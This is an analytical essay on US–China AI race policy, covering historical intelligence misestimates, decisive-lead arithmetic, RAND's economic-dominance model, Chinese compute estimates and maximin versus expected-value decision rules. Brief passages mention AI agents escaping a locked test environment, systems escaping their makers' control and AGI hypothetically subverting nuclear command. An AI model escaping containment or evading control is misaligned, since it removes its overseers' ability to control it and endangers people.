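The physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. German chemists had discovered fission, and many of the physicists were refugees who knew what Hitler might do with a monopoly on the bomb. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941, and at its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP.

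In June 1942, when the American project was just starting, Germany decided against a crash effort. Belfield gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too late to affect the war. The army needed the raw materials and workers for other weapons. And Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, couldn't rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

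Nobody in the American project knew this, and work continued at full speed. In the autumn of 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague that there was no German programme to deter, and he resigned. He was the only scientist to leave for this reason, and officials threatened him with deportation to stop him from telling the others why. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

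Belfield estimates that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, because governments would have struggled to justify such spending in peacetime. He adds that the Soviet Union caught up so fast only because it had spied on the project. The decade is a guess, since physicists in several countries understood fission by 1939, and the United States and the Soviet Union would still have had reasons to want a bomb after the war. But even a delay of a few years would have changed who was in power when the first bombs appeared. Stalin died in 1953, and Belfield thinks international control might have had a better chance after that.

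### Belfield and Ruhl on starting and stopping

Belfield used the German bomb and the missile gap to warn AI researchers against joining a sprint before they have good evidence that a rival is sprinting. He worried that they might join one because they thought the rival had a non-negligible chance (more than 10%) of being first.

Christian Ruhl, who studied military AI, replied in the comments that Belfield had left out the case in which the physicists' fears were correct. The scientists of 1939 could not know what Hitler would decide in 1942, and one possible outcome was that a murderous regime would get the bomb first and become a permanent regional or global power. Ruhl suspected hindsight bias. He thought scepticism is not obviously the right response to great uncertainty, and that the decision to build the bomb was right given what Americans knew at the time.

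Belfield accepted much of this. His post had already conceded that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante" to join a project meant to deter Germany, and in his reply he called the decisions of 1939–42 and 1957–59 defensible. He also said that accurate information would have been very valuable in 1942 and 1957, and that when it arrived, in 1944 and 1961, it didn't stop either build-up.

The two then wrote *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* together for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They agreed that American scientists were "surely right" to push for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme, that some sprints are justified, and that even a mistaken one is not always harmful. But they thought better intelligence could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project and delayed the ICBM, which left presidents only minutes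 to respond to a warning of attack. They advised collecting a lot of intelligence about other states and assessing it soberly.

This seems like the right resolution of the disagreement, because starting the project and continuing it were different decisions. In 1941 a planner comparing p × L with C could reasonably have put the chance of a German bomb at 20% or more and started work. By the end of 1944 the chance was close to zero, and the same planner should have asked what the project was now for. Possible answers included ending the war with Japan and getting ahead of the Soviet Union, and most of the money had already been spent. But those were new reasons, and hardly anyone seems to have compared them with the dangers of finishing the bomb except Rotblat, who then left the project.

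One commenter pointed out that other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the same information as Rotblat. Belfield agreed that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one. Once a sprint is under way, the project has staff, budgets and people whose careers depend on it. Someone who uses the inequality to justify racing should include in C the harm of being unable to stop.

### When the estimates were too low

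If Americans had always overestimated their enemies, a planner could simply discount every alarming forecast. They didn't.

On 24 August 1949, CIA analysts circulated a report giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested one five days later (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). According to the National Security Archive, the analysts repeated the mid-1953 date in another paper about three weeks after the test, three days before President Truman announced it.

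The analysts' worst-case estimate was also too late. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviet Union would move as fast as the Manhattan Project had, and calculated that January 1950 was the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. A later version, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even "remotely possible". But the Soviet Union had advantages that the Americans had lacked: stolen information, captured German scientists and the certainty that a bomb would work.

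Analysts also discounted a good clue. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside a nuclear programme, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts instead trusted pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little uranium for that. A worst-case estimate covers only the dangers its authors consider possible, and this one left out the chance that a follower could move faster than a pioneer. That is a serious possibility in AI too if a rival can steal algorithms or finished models.

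The estimates of Soviet ICBMs swung from far too high to far too low within a few years, according to the figures Garthoff collected.

| Forecast made | For | ICBMs forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1961 | up to 500 | 4 |
| June 1961 (Air Force) | mid-1965 | up to 1,150 | 209 |
| October 1963 | mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
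| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

Wohlstetter (1974) made the best-known case that Americans had underestimated the Soviet Union. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, he went through the US defence secretary's annual statements from 1962 onwards and found 51 long-term predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that he could check. The middle of the predicted range exceeded the actual number only twice, and even the top of the range was too low in 42 cases. The top figures were meant to be cautious, since the defence secretary had said they were higher than anything in the national intelligence estimates. For ICBMs, the middle of the range averaged 67% of the actual number.

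Wohlstetter thought that officials had overreacted to their embarrassment over the missile gap and had also assumed that Soviet leaders would be content with enough missiles to destroy a few American cities. He found that even during the missile gap, when Americans overestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs, they underestimated the number of shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe. The two errors roughly cancelled out in the total.

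An article in the New York Review of Books disputed Wohlstetter's conclusion, arguing that the Soviet threat had rarely turned out worse than the estimated "worst case" and that officials usually overestimated it. That fits the bomber and missile gaps but is hard to reconcile with the 1960s. Still, Wohlstetter's count is weaker evidence than it looks. All 51 predictions come from one decade and concern one military build-up, and Wohlstetter (1974) noted in a sequel that only two defence secretaries had made them. If officials misjudged how large a force Soviet leaders wanted, they would repeat that mistake every year and produce dozens of wrong predictions.

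Wohlstetter was also arguing for a policy. Warnke (2019), in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, describes the articles as an attack on arms control and on better relations with Moscow. Even so, Wohlstetter wrote that officials sometimes overestimate, sometimes underestimate and sometimes get it right.

The arms control advocate Paul C. Warnke, the younger Warnke's grandfather, replied to him in 1975. He didn't dispute the numbers but argued that they didn't matter, because neither side could turn a lead in nuclear weapons into political or military gain. The 1960s support him to some extent. The United States underestimated the Soviet missile force by hundreds, and deterrence still held. This is what the flat line predicts, and it is the best evidence in this history that errors in missile counts were tolerable once both sides could retaliate. It is little reassurance about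 a technology that does have a winning threshold, where an underestimate of that size might be fatal.

In the 1970s, American estimates of Soviet missiles were again too high. Garthoff writes that the low forecasts of the 1960s increased alarm about Soviet missiles in the following years. Many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which accurate Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. Pavel Podvig concludes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the United States had seriously overestimated those missiles and the window never existed.

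### How much six cases can show

Americans overestimated the enemy in four of these six episodes (the German bomb, the bomber gap, the missile gap and the window of vulnerability) and underestimated it in two (the first Soviet bomb and the Soviet ICBMs of the 1960s). Even if the six were independent and fairly chosen, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate of overestimation would run from about 22% to 96%, which is too wide to help much in deciding how far to discount a warning about Chinese AI.

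The cases are not independent, since five of them involve the same two countries and some of the errors were reactions to earlier ones. They are not a fair sample either, because writers pick cases that suit their argument. When a commenter objected that Belfield had concentrated on two examples that supported the same conclusion, Belfield agreed that they could not establish a pattern. He had wanted to give researchers a memorable story that would make them check whether they were really in a race. He thought there were reasons to expect overestimates to be more common than underestimates, such as the money that military organisations can gain from overestimating a rival, but said somebody would need to do the research.

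A few cases can still refute a general claim. The ICBM forecasts of the 1960s show that officials don't always exaggerate, and the Soviet bomb shows that a rival can exceed even a worst-case estimate. The record is much weaker evidence about the disaster that worries advocates of an AI race, because no enemy in the six cases gained a decisive advantage and used it. If Germany had built a bomb in 1944, historians would probably describe the Manhattan Project as too slow, and nobody would cite it as a warning against racing.

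Aerial and satellite photographs did more to correct the supposed bomber and missile gaps than any change in analysts' caution. They worked because bombers and missile sites are large and stay in place long enough to count. Before the photographs, Americans had to judge the boasts of Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who claimed to be turning out missiles "like sausages" and had good reason to exaggerate. Belfield and Ruhl think the situation with AI may be more like the years before the photographs. Software is harder to verify than most weapons, and they cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who has argued that a country could fairly easily fake an advance and push its rivals into an expensive effort to copy it.

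## How large a lead would be decisive, and how much a rival could hide

Anyone who fears a secret Chinese lead in AI assumes both that a lead of some size would be decisive and that China could hide one that large. Satellite photographs ended fears of a missile gap by showing how few missiles the Soviet Union had built. Nobody has an equally clear picture of a rival's software or knows how large a lead in AI would be decisive.

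To hold a decisive lead in secret, a rival that appears to be behind has to hide both the apparent gap and the lead itself. Suppose Chinese models look six months behind American ones, and a twelve-month lead would be decisive. China would have to hide 18 months of progress, six to draw level and twelve to pull ahead. If American companies also had unreleased models three months better than their public ones, China would have to hide 21 months. But if a one-month lead were enough, it would have to hide only seven months, or ten with the unreleased American models. The argument for assuming the worst is therefore much stronger if a very short lead can be decisive.

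### How months could turn into dominance

The best reason to think a short lead could be decisive is that AI might speed up AI research. Suppose a leader is six months ahead when its systems become good enough to do most of the research, and progress becomes four times as fast. By the time the follower reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made as much progress as would once have taken 24 months. If its newer systems speed up research again, the gap in progress keeps growing, although the follower is still only six months behind in time.

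*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), uses an estimate by the researchers Eth and Davidson that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal 18 to 36 months of progress at the old pace.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a leader might need to be many steps ahead. In their example, AI capability comes in numbered levels, and a state at level 30 might be able to dominate a state at level 15 but not one at level 29. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level, AI lets a state dominate any rival even one level behind. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, would partly answer this objection, because a lead of the same length would span more levels. A six-month lead amounts to three levels if the leader climbs one level every two months,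 and twelve if it climbs four times as fast.

They also doubt that a leader could keep such a gap open. A follower can distil the leading model, by training its own model on the leader's outputs, or steal it. AI companies are generally at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, and no quick fix would take them to level four or five. A state that expected to be dominated might also sabotage the leader's data centres or even bomb them.

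All of this works best against a visible lead, because a company cannot distil a model it has no access to, and a government cannot sabotage a project it has not found. A secret lead could therefore last longer than an open one of the same size, but secrecy would prevent the leader from selling the model or learning from how millions of customers used it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give another reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would give one state a decisive advantage. Faster and less careful development makes loss of control more likely, and if nobody controls the most powerful systems, no state has a decisive advantage. For these reasons they cut the payoff to a state that races alone from 4 points to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, so a state no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. The numbers only show the order of the outcomes, so the change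 reflects their judgement and adds no evidence for it. The risk of losing control does lower the chance that China would dominate the world, but it could hardly reassure a planner in Washington, because a Chinese system that escaped its makers would endanger Americans too.

### Defeating nuclear retaliation

A state far ahead in AI would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let it overcome them (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House). AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed practically every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence.

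A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of weapons at the same time. Suppose the target has 200 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is about 13% (0.99^200), and on average two survive. For a 90% chance of complete success, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance of destroying each weapon. The attacker's odds of complete success would be better if the chances were linked, for example because one breakthrough in sensors revealed every submarine. But nobody could rehearse such an attack, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate its chances. The target could also make the attack harder by adding decoys.

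A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because bombs can arrive by other means. Fearon suggests that a country facing such a shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, the way traffickers already move huge volumes of drugs. Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defence.

Aschenbrenner expects better sensors, drone swarms and cheap interceptors to defeat a nuclear deterrent. He and Fearon disagree partly about time. Fearon's countermeasures include cutting command systems off from outside networks and, in one suggestion he passes on, moving missile submarines to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. A government would need time to carry these out, and would first have to notice that it needed them. If AI compressed decades of military research into a year or two, the target might not finish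 its countermeasures in time. But the attacker would also have to build and deploy its new weapons, and Fearon thinks this would involve thousands of decisions about factories, suppliers and training that no amount of intelligence could skip.

Weisiger (2025) makes a similar case about conventional war in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for Perry World House. Generals try to be unpredictable, which limits what a cleverer opponent can achieve. In rock, paper, scissors, even a genius wins only about a third of the rounds against someone who chooses at random. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a gamble that faster French and British reactions could have turned into a disaster. A superhuman planner might pick the best gamble, but it could still fail.

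Speed would help more, since AI could direct drone swarms much faster than people can. But Weisiger points to Ukraine, where both sides have answered better drones with jamming and netting. Modern firepower also destroys equipment so quickly that an army's advantage would depend on how fast it could replace its losses. Even a country that won would have to govern the loser. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Iraq and Afghanistan for reasons other than a lack of military power.

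Weisiger thinks cyberattack is the area where AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. Even there, he sees no reliable way for it to cross an air gap, the physical separation of a computer system from outside networks. OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment in July 2026, which is some evidence that isolation can fail when its designers expect it to work. However, a software barrier is easier to cross than a physical one, and nuclear command systems can have both.

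A decisive advantage looks much easier to get over states without nuclear weapons than over the United States, China or Russia. Fearon and Weisiger give good reasons to expect that a lead of a few months would not be enough against a nuclear state that kept adapting its forces. Their arguments are weaker if AI can keep finding new ways around those forces faster than people can respond.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

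A state might also become so much richer than its rivals that they could never catch up. Sytsma calls this a decisive economic advantage and models it as a contest between a leading bloc and a following one, with gaps in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and their hardware. The follower tends to close these gaps by imitating and investing. But better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

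When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended, two equations describe how the first two gaps change:

change in x = λₓ·x + β·z

change in z = ρ·x + λ_z·z

Here x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in use, both measured in logarithms. A negative λₓ or λ_z means that the corresponding gap tends to close by itself. β is how much quality improves with wider use, and ρ is how much use widens with better quality. Both gaps shrink to nothing if λₓ + λ_z is below zero and λₓ × λ_z is greater than β × ρ; otherwise, even a small lead grows.

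One of Sytsma's examples sets both λs at −0.2 and β and ρ at 0.9. The forces closing the gap multiply to 0.04 and the forces widening it to 0.81, so the leader pulls away, although each gap would have closed by itself. In another example, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The closing forces then multiply to 0.0625 and the widening forces to 0.005, so the follower catches up. The model represents an intelligence explosion by setting λₓ above zero, which means that better AI directly speeds up further progress.

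Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start ranged from 3 to 24 months, and investment adjusted quickly or slowly. The gaps closed in about a fifth of the simulations, while in about half the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years.

| Length of head start | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
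|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In this model, making the head start eight times as long raised the chance of a 100-fold gap by only 16 to 20 percentage points. The chance depends much more on how strongly each advance contributes to the next. No particular number of months is decisive, because a three-month lead can grow without limit and a two-year lead can vanish, depending on the model's parameter values.

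Economic dominance occurred in about half of the simulations in the table, but that share isn't an estimate of its real probability, because it depends on how often the simulations included an intelligence explosion. Sytsma drew λₓ uniformly from the range −0.3 to 0.5, which produced an explosion in about five-eighths of all the simulations. An explosion was present in 96% of the simulations with a 100-fold gap. Together, these figures imply that roughly 78% of the simulations with an explosion ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of those without. Someone who thought an explosion had a 10% chance, and accepted everything else in the model, would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13%.

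The top of the range for λₓ is partly a guess, because Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimates and then assumed that half of software progress matters for overall AI quality and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after rivals imitate it.

In the simulations, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich as its rival if there was an explosion, in which AI progress feeds on itself, and usually longer if there wasn't. That is slow compared with the sudden victory that worries advocates of racing. Once the leader was five times as rich, a medium-strength attempt to restrict its chips and supply chains prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases without an explosion, but in only 6% of the cases with one. Earlier attempts worked better whether or not there was an explosion. So the premise that a latecomer cannot recover looks fairly strong if there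 is an explosion, but fairly weak otherwise.

Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. Sytsma doesn't offer the results as a forecast or claim that a rich enough state could coerce the others. The American economy is already far more than 100 times the size of North Korea's, but, as Fearon points out, the United States can't safely invade North Korea or make it give up its weapons.

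### What outsiders can see of China's AI

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, used commercial satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much power each building could use from the cooling equipment on the roofs, and which chips were inside from Huawei's sales. They concluded that the site has as much computing capacity as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Their 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

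The images also show how hard it is to build such a site in secret. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), workers began clearing land in October 2023, giving anyone watching 20 months' notice before June 2025, when a satellite image showed the cooling fans spinning and the first AI building was running. Epoch AI expects the site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. Of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed it.

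National totals are much less certain. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count, which includes ordinary data centres, is just over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes a much larger gap, in which even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. That would require Huawei to start from less than a two-hundredth of Nvidia's output. Different baselines and Nvidia's growth may explain some of the disagreement, but a planner shouldn't treat either figure as exact.

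China also rents computing capacity abroad. ServerNews (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, relayed a South China Morning Post report that China's remote access to foreign cloud services amounts to about a million H100s in 2026 and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity and close to that of Colossus 2. Many customers presumably share this capacity, so no single project is likely to have all of it, but satellite images of China would not show any of it.

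Comparing published models is a more direct way to measure the lead, and it shows a much narrower gap. Kyle Chan told the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that China's best models trail American ones "by several months or more". Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. In June, David Sacks estimated the gap at six to nine months.

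An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington thinks distillation is the main reason Chinese companies got so close with so much less computing capacity (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. These opinions are anonymous and don't establish how much of the gap distillation closed.

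How Chinese companies got close to the leader would affect how much a planner should fear a secret lead. A company that depends on distillation needs someone else's better model to copy, so it can stay close behind the leader but will struggle to overtake it. If Chinese researchers got close mainly through better algorithms of their own, they could also be using unpublished ones to get ahead.

There is less evidence about China's aims. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that in 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, found that neither public rhetoric nor public evidence about investment and the concentration of resources supported the view that China was racing to AGI. They add that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries and companies were giving away the weights of many frontier models, all of which would be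 odd in a real race.

The evidence since then is mostly indirect. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. In September 2026, Everlyn and colleagues could still point to a run of impressive open-weight Chinese models, which a government seeking secret dominance would have little reason to let companies give away. At Horinger, only one new building was under construction in August. None of this looks like a crash programme, but outsiders can learn more from it about what Chinese companies are doing than about what Chinese leaders want. A secret project would also leave little trace in speeches and published budgets.

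### The worst plausible case and the worst conceivable one

Fearon compares some discussions of AGI to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go along. Someone imagines AGI taking over a country's nuclear command system. Someone else suggests an air gap, and the reply is that the AGI could brainwash the officers. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, there is a new threat to counter every defence. Fearon thinks the only rational response would then be to destroy such research everywhere. Racing to get these powers first would make little sense, because people couldn't trust even their own government with them.

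The worst conceivable case is the most dangerous one a planner can imagine that is physically possible. The worst plausible case must also fit what is known about a rival's chips, electricity and talent, with generous allowance for error. A planner who works from the plausible case has to say which facts would be different if it were true, and can then check them.

AI chips need a type of fast memory that China has struggled to make. Epoch AI estimated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get from Chinese suppliers, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia in 2028.

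If the Chinese government had secretly put every Ascend 910C chip that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 into a single project, it would have had roughly 60% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Huawei had sold 907,000 of the chips, according to Cottier and Bye, and each has about 76% of an H100's performance, so the project would have had the equivalent of about 690,000 H100s. It could also have used older Huawei chips, imported Nvidia chips and rented capacity. But Chinese companies run public services on many of the same chips, and people would probably have noticed if those services had suddenly got worse.

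A smaller share might be enough, because American computing capacity is split among companies too. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts Google's share of the world's advanced capacity at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5% to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. China's whole share was about 15%, so a national project that used most of it could have matched a leading American company. In the group's scenario *AI 2027*, China starts pooling its capacity this way in 2026 and stays only three to six months behind.

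The United States could loosen these limits by selling China more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies, describes a scenario for 2028 in which China catches up with the United States or even overtakes it "on the back of American compute". The United States can count the chips it sells legally, but finding out who uses them is harder, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for a scheme to verify customers' identities.

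Power limits China much less than chips do. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's huge expansion of electricity supply as its advantage. Talent is a weak limit too, since Chinese companies have clearly hired people who can build models close to the frontier. A large secret project would have to take some of these people away from public work.

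A planner who counts only chips, power and people can still be surprised by a rival's model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls can hold back a whole industry more easily than a single training run. A country without enough chips to serve hundreds of millions of users may still have enough to train one very strong model, which its makers could keep to themselves.

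Algorithmic advances are harder still to rule out, because they need no new buildings. Sytsma uses an estimate that better software doubles what AI developers can do with the same chips about every six months. At that rate, a project with a fourteenth of its rival's computing capacity, as at Horinger, would need algorithms about 23 months ahead to match it. A lead that large would be hard to hide, but the small gap between published Chinese and American models suggests that computing capacity matters less than this calculation implies. One exceptional idea could also be worth several doublings.

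Theft could also produce a sudden jump, but copying the best American model would only let a rival match it. To get ahead, the rival would have to improve the stolen model faster than its makers, who have more chips. Theft is therefore a better reason to fear that an American lead could suddenly disappear than to fear that China already has a large secret lead.

### What a fixed lag is worth as progress speeds up

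METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. At this pace, a country nine months behind would have models with horizons of less than five hours.

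If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every T months, a leader that is m months ahead can handle tasks 2^(m/T) times as long as its rival can. The same lag therefore matters much more when T is short.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 5.7 times | 32 times |

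By the same arithmetic, faster AI progress could shorten the lead needed for a decisive advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that a state could dominate its rivals once its AI could handle tasks ten times as long as theirs. It would need a lead of about 23 months if the length of tasks AI could handle doubled every seven months, twelve months at METR's current rate, and six months if progress became twice as fast again. A three-month error in intelligence about a rival might be harmless at the slowest of these rates, but at the fastest it would be half of the decisive lead.

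At METR's current rate, if China looked six months behind, it would have to be hiding 18 months of progress to have that tenfold lead. Its secret models would need to handle tasks 32 times as long as its best public models can, probably with less computing capacity than the Americans have. That is conceivable but doesn't seem plausible on the evidence of late 2026. A secret lead of a month or two is more plausible, since China might need to hide only seven or eight months of progress. A lead that small would be decisive only if AI research were about to speed up dramatically and the leader could turn its new software into power over nuclear-armed states before they reacted.

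Factories may not speed up as much as software does. A state that needed thousands of interceptors or millions of drones would have to build them, and satellites could observe the work, as they observed Huawei clearing land at Horinger. A rival that relied on cyberattacks would need no such construction and might give very little warning.

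## Whether choosing for the worst case is a sound rule

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that a large secret Chinese lead in AI is unlikely, but nobody can rule one out. Some planners think the possibility alone justifies acting, because domination by a rival would be so bad. Whether they are right depends partly on how a government should choose when it doesn't know what its rival is doing.

### Three rules for the same choice

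Suppose a government can race, hold back, or prepare without racing, for example by guarding its laboratories and watching its rival closely. The rival is either holding back or secretly racing. The invented scores below run from 0 (domination by the rival) to 100 (a safe world in which neither side races).

| Option | Rival holds back | Rival sprints in secret | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
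| Race | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Prepare without racing | 85 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Hold back | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

A planner who maximises expected value multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results. If there is a 10% chance that the rival is sprinting, holding back scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, while preparing scores 79.5 and racing 58. Holding back is best if the chance of a sprint is below one third, preparing is best between one third and about 71%, and racing is best above that.

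A planner who uses maximin looks only at each option's worst score. Racing has the highest worst score, so the planner races whether the chance of a sprint is 80% or one in a million.

A planner who follows minimax regret chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between a result and the best one available in the same circumstances. A government that races against a restrained rival gets 60 when it could have had 100, a regret of 40. One that holds back against a sprinting rival gets 0 when it could have had 40, also a regret of 40. A government that prepares never has a regret above 15, so the planner will prepare.

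With a 10% chance of a sprint, the three rules therefore give three different answers. At 50%, expected value and minimax regret both favour preparing, and at 80%, expected value and maximin both favour racing. To use maximin, a planner only has to rank the results from best to worst. Minimax regret also requires estimating how much better one result is than another, and expected value requires both that and an estimate of how likely each result is.

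*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts that the statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in a 1950 book. Leonard Savage reviewed the book a year later, objected that considering only the worst case was too pessimistic, and suggested the approach that became minimax regret. Writers on precaution still disagree about which rule to prefer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits lost through caution, while Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst.

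### Whether states respond to possibility or probability

Realists in international relations see world politics as a competition among self-interested states. *Dueling Realisms* (Brooks, 1997) divides them into two groups. Neorealists, led by Kenneth Waltz, hold that the mere possibility of conflict shapes what states do, so a rational state always guards against it. The other group, which Brooks calls postclassical realists, think states weigh the probability of an attack and may accept a little more military risk in return for a large economic gain.

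Brooks found three reasons for the neorealist view. War can destroy a state, so even a small chance of it calls for great caution. Nobody can be certain of another state's intentions, and friendly ones may turn hostile. And a state can rely only on its own defences to protect it from attack.

These reasons closely match three premises of the case for racing: that losing would be irreversible, that rivals are hard to observe, and that racing offers protection. Brooks accepts that all three reasons might hold, but points out that they "by no means" compel a rational state to plan for the worst, as neorealists simply assume it will.

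The enormous harm a war would do is a reason to take even a small chance of it seriously, but a 20% chance is still a stronger reason than a 1% chance. If planners can't tell what a rival wants, they should take several possibilities seriously, including that the rival is also afraid. And because a state has no other protector, its own preparations are important, but only if they work.

Brooks thinks most of what Waltz's theory explains depends on its assumption that states plan for the worst case. The lack of a world government makes states avoid cooperation only if they are also very fearful.

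Some states have put their economies ahead of the greatest possible military protection. Brooks mentions Britain in the mid-1930s, the Soviet Union in the late 1980s and Ukraine in the 1990s. A neorealist could reply that Britain was at war with Germany by 1939 and that Russia later invaded Ukraine. Those outcomes may count against the choices, but they don't show that Britain or Ukraine should have ignored probabilities, since a planner who thought an attack fairly likely would also have wanted stronger defences.

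### When maximin makes sense

The best defence of maximin applies under what economists call Knightian uncertainty, when a planner can list the possible outcomes but has no basis for saying how likely each one is. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has good grounds for an answer. The chance that a rival will use superintelligence to dominate the world seems just as hard to estimate.

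The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin was suitable only in unusual situations. Sunstein quotes three conditions that Rawls gave:

- The person choosing has no reliable probabilities.
- The person cares very little about doing better than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to results that the person could hardly accept.

Rawls had in mind people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor in it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied the same conditions to threats such as climate change. In one of his examples, option A either wins you $100 or gets you shot, and option B either wins you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, B is the sensible choice, because the extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

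Gardiner added that the worst case must be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that many defenders of precaution set a similar limit, which Henry Shue calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". This requirement would exclude a Chinese superintelligence built without chips, but perhaps not a hidden Chinese lead of a month or two.

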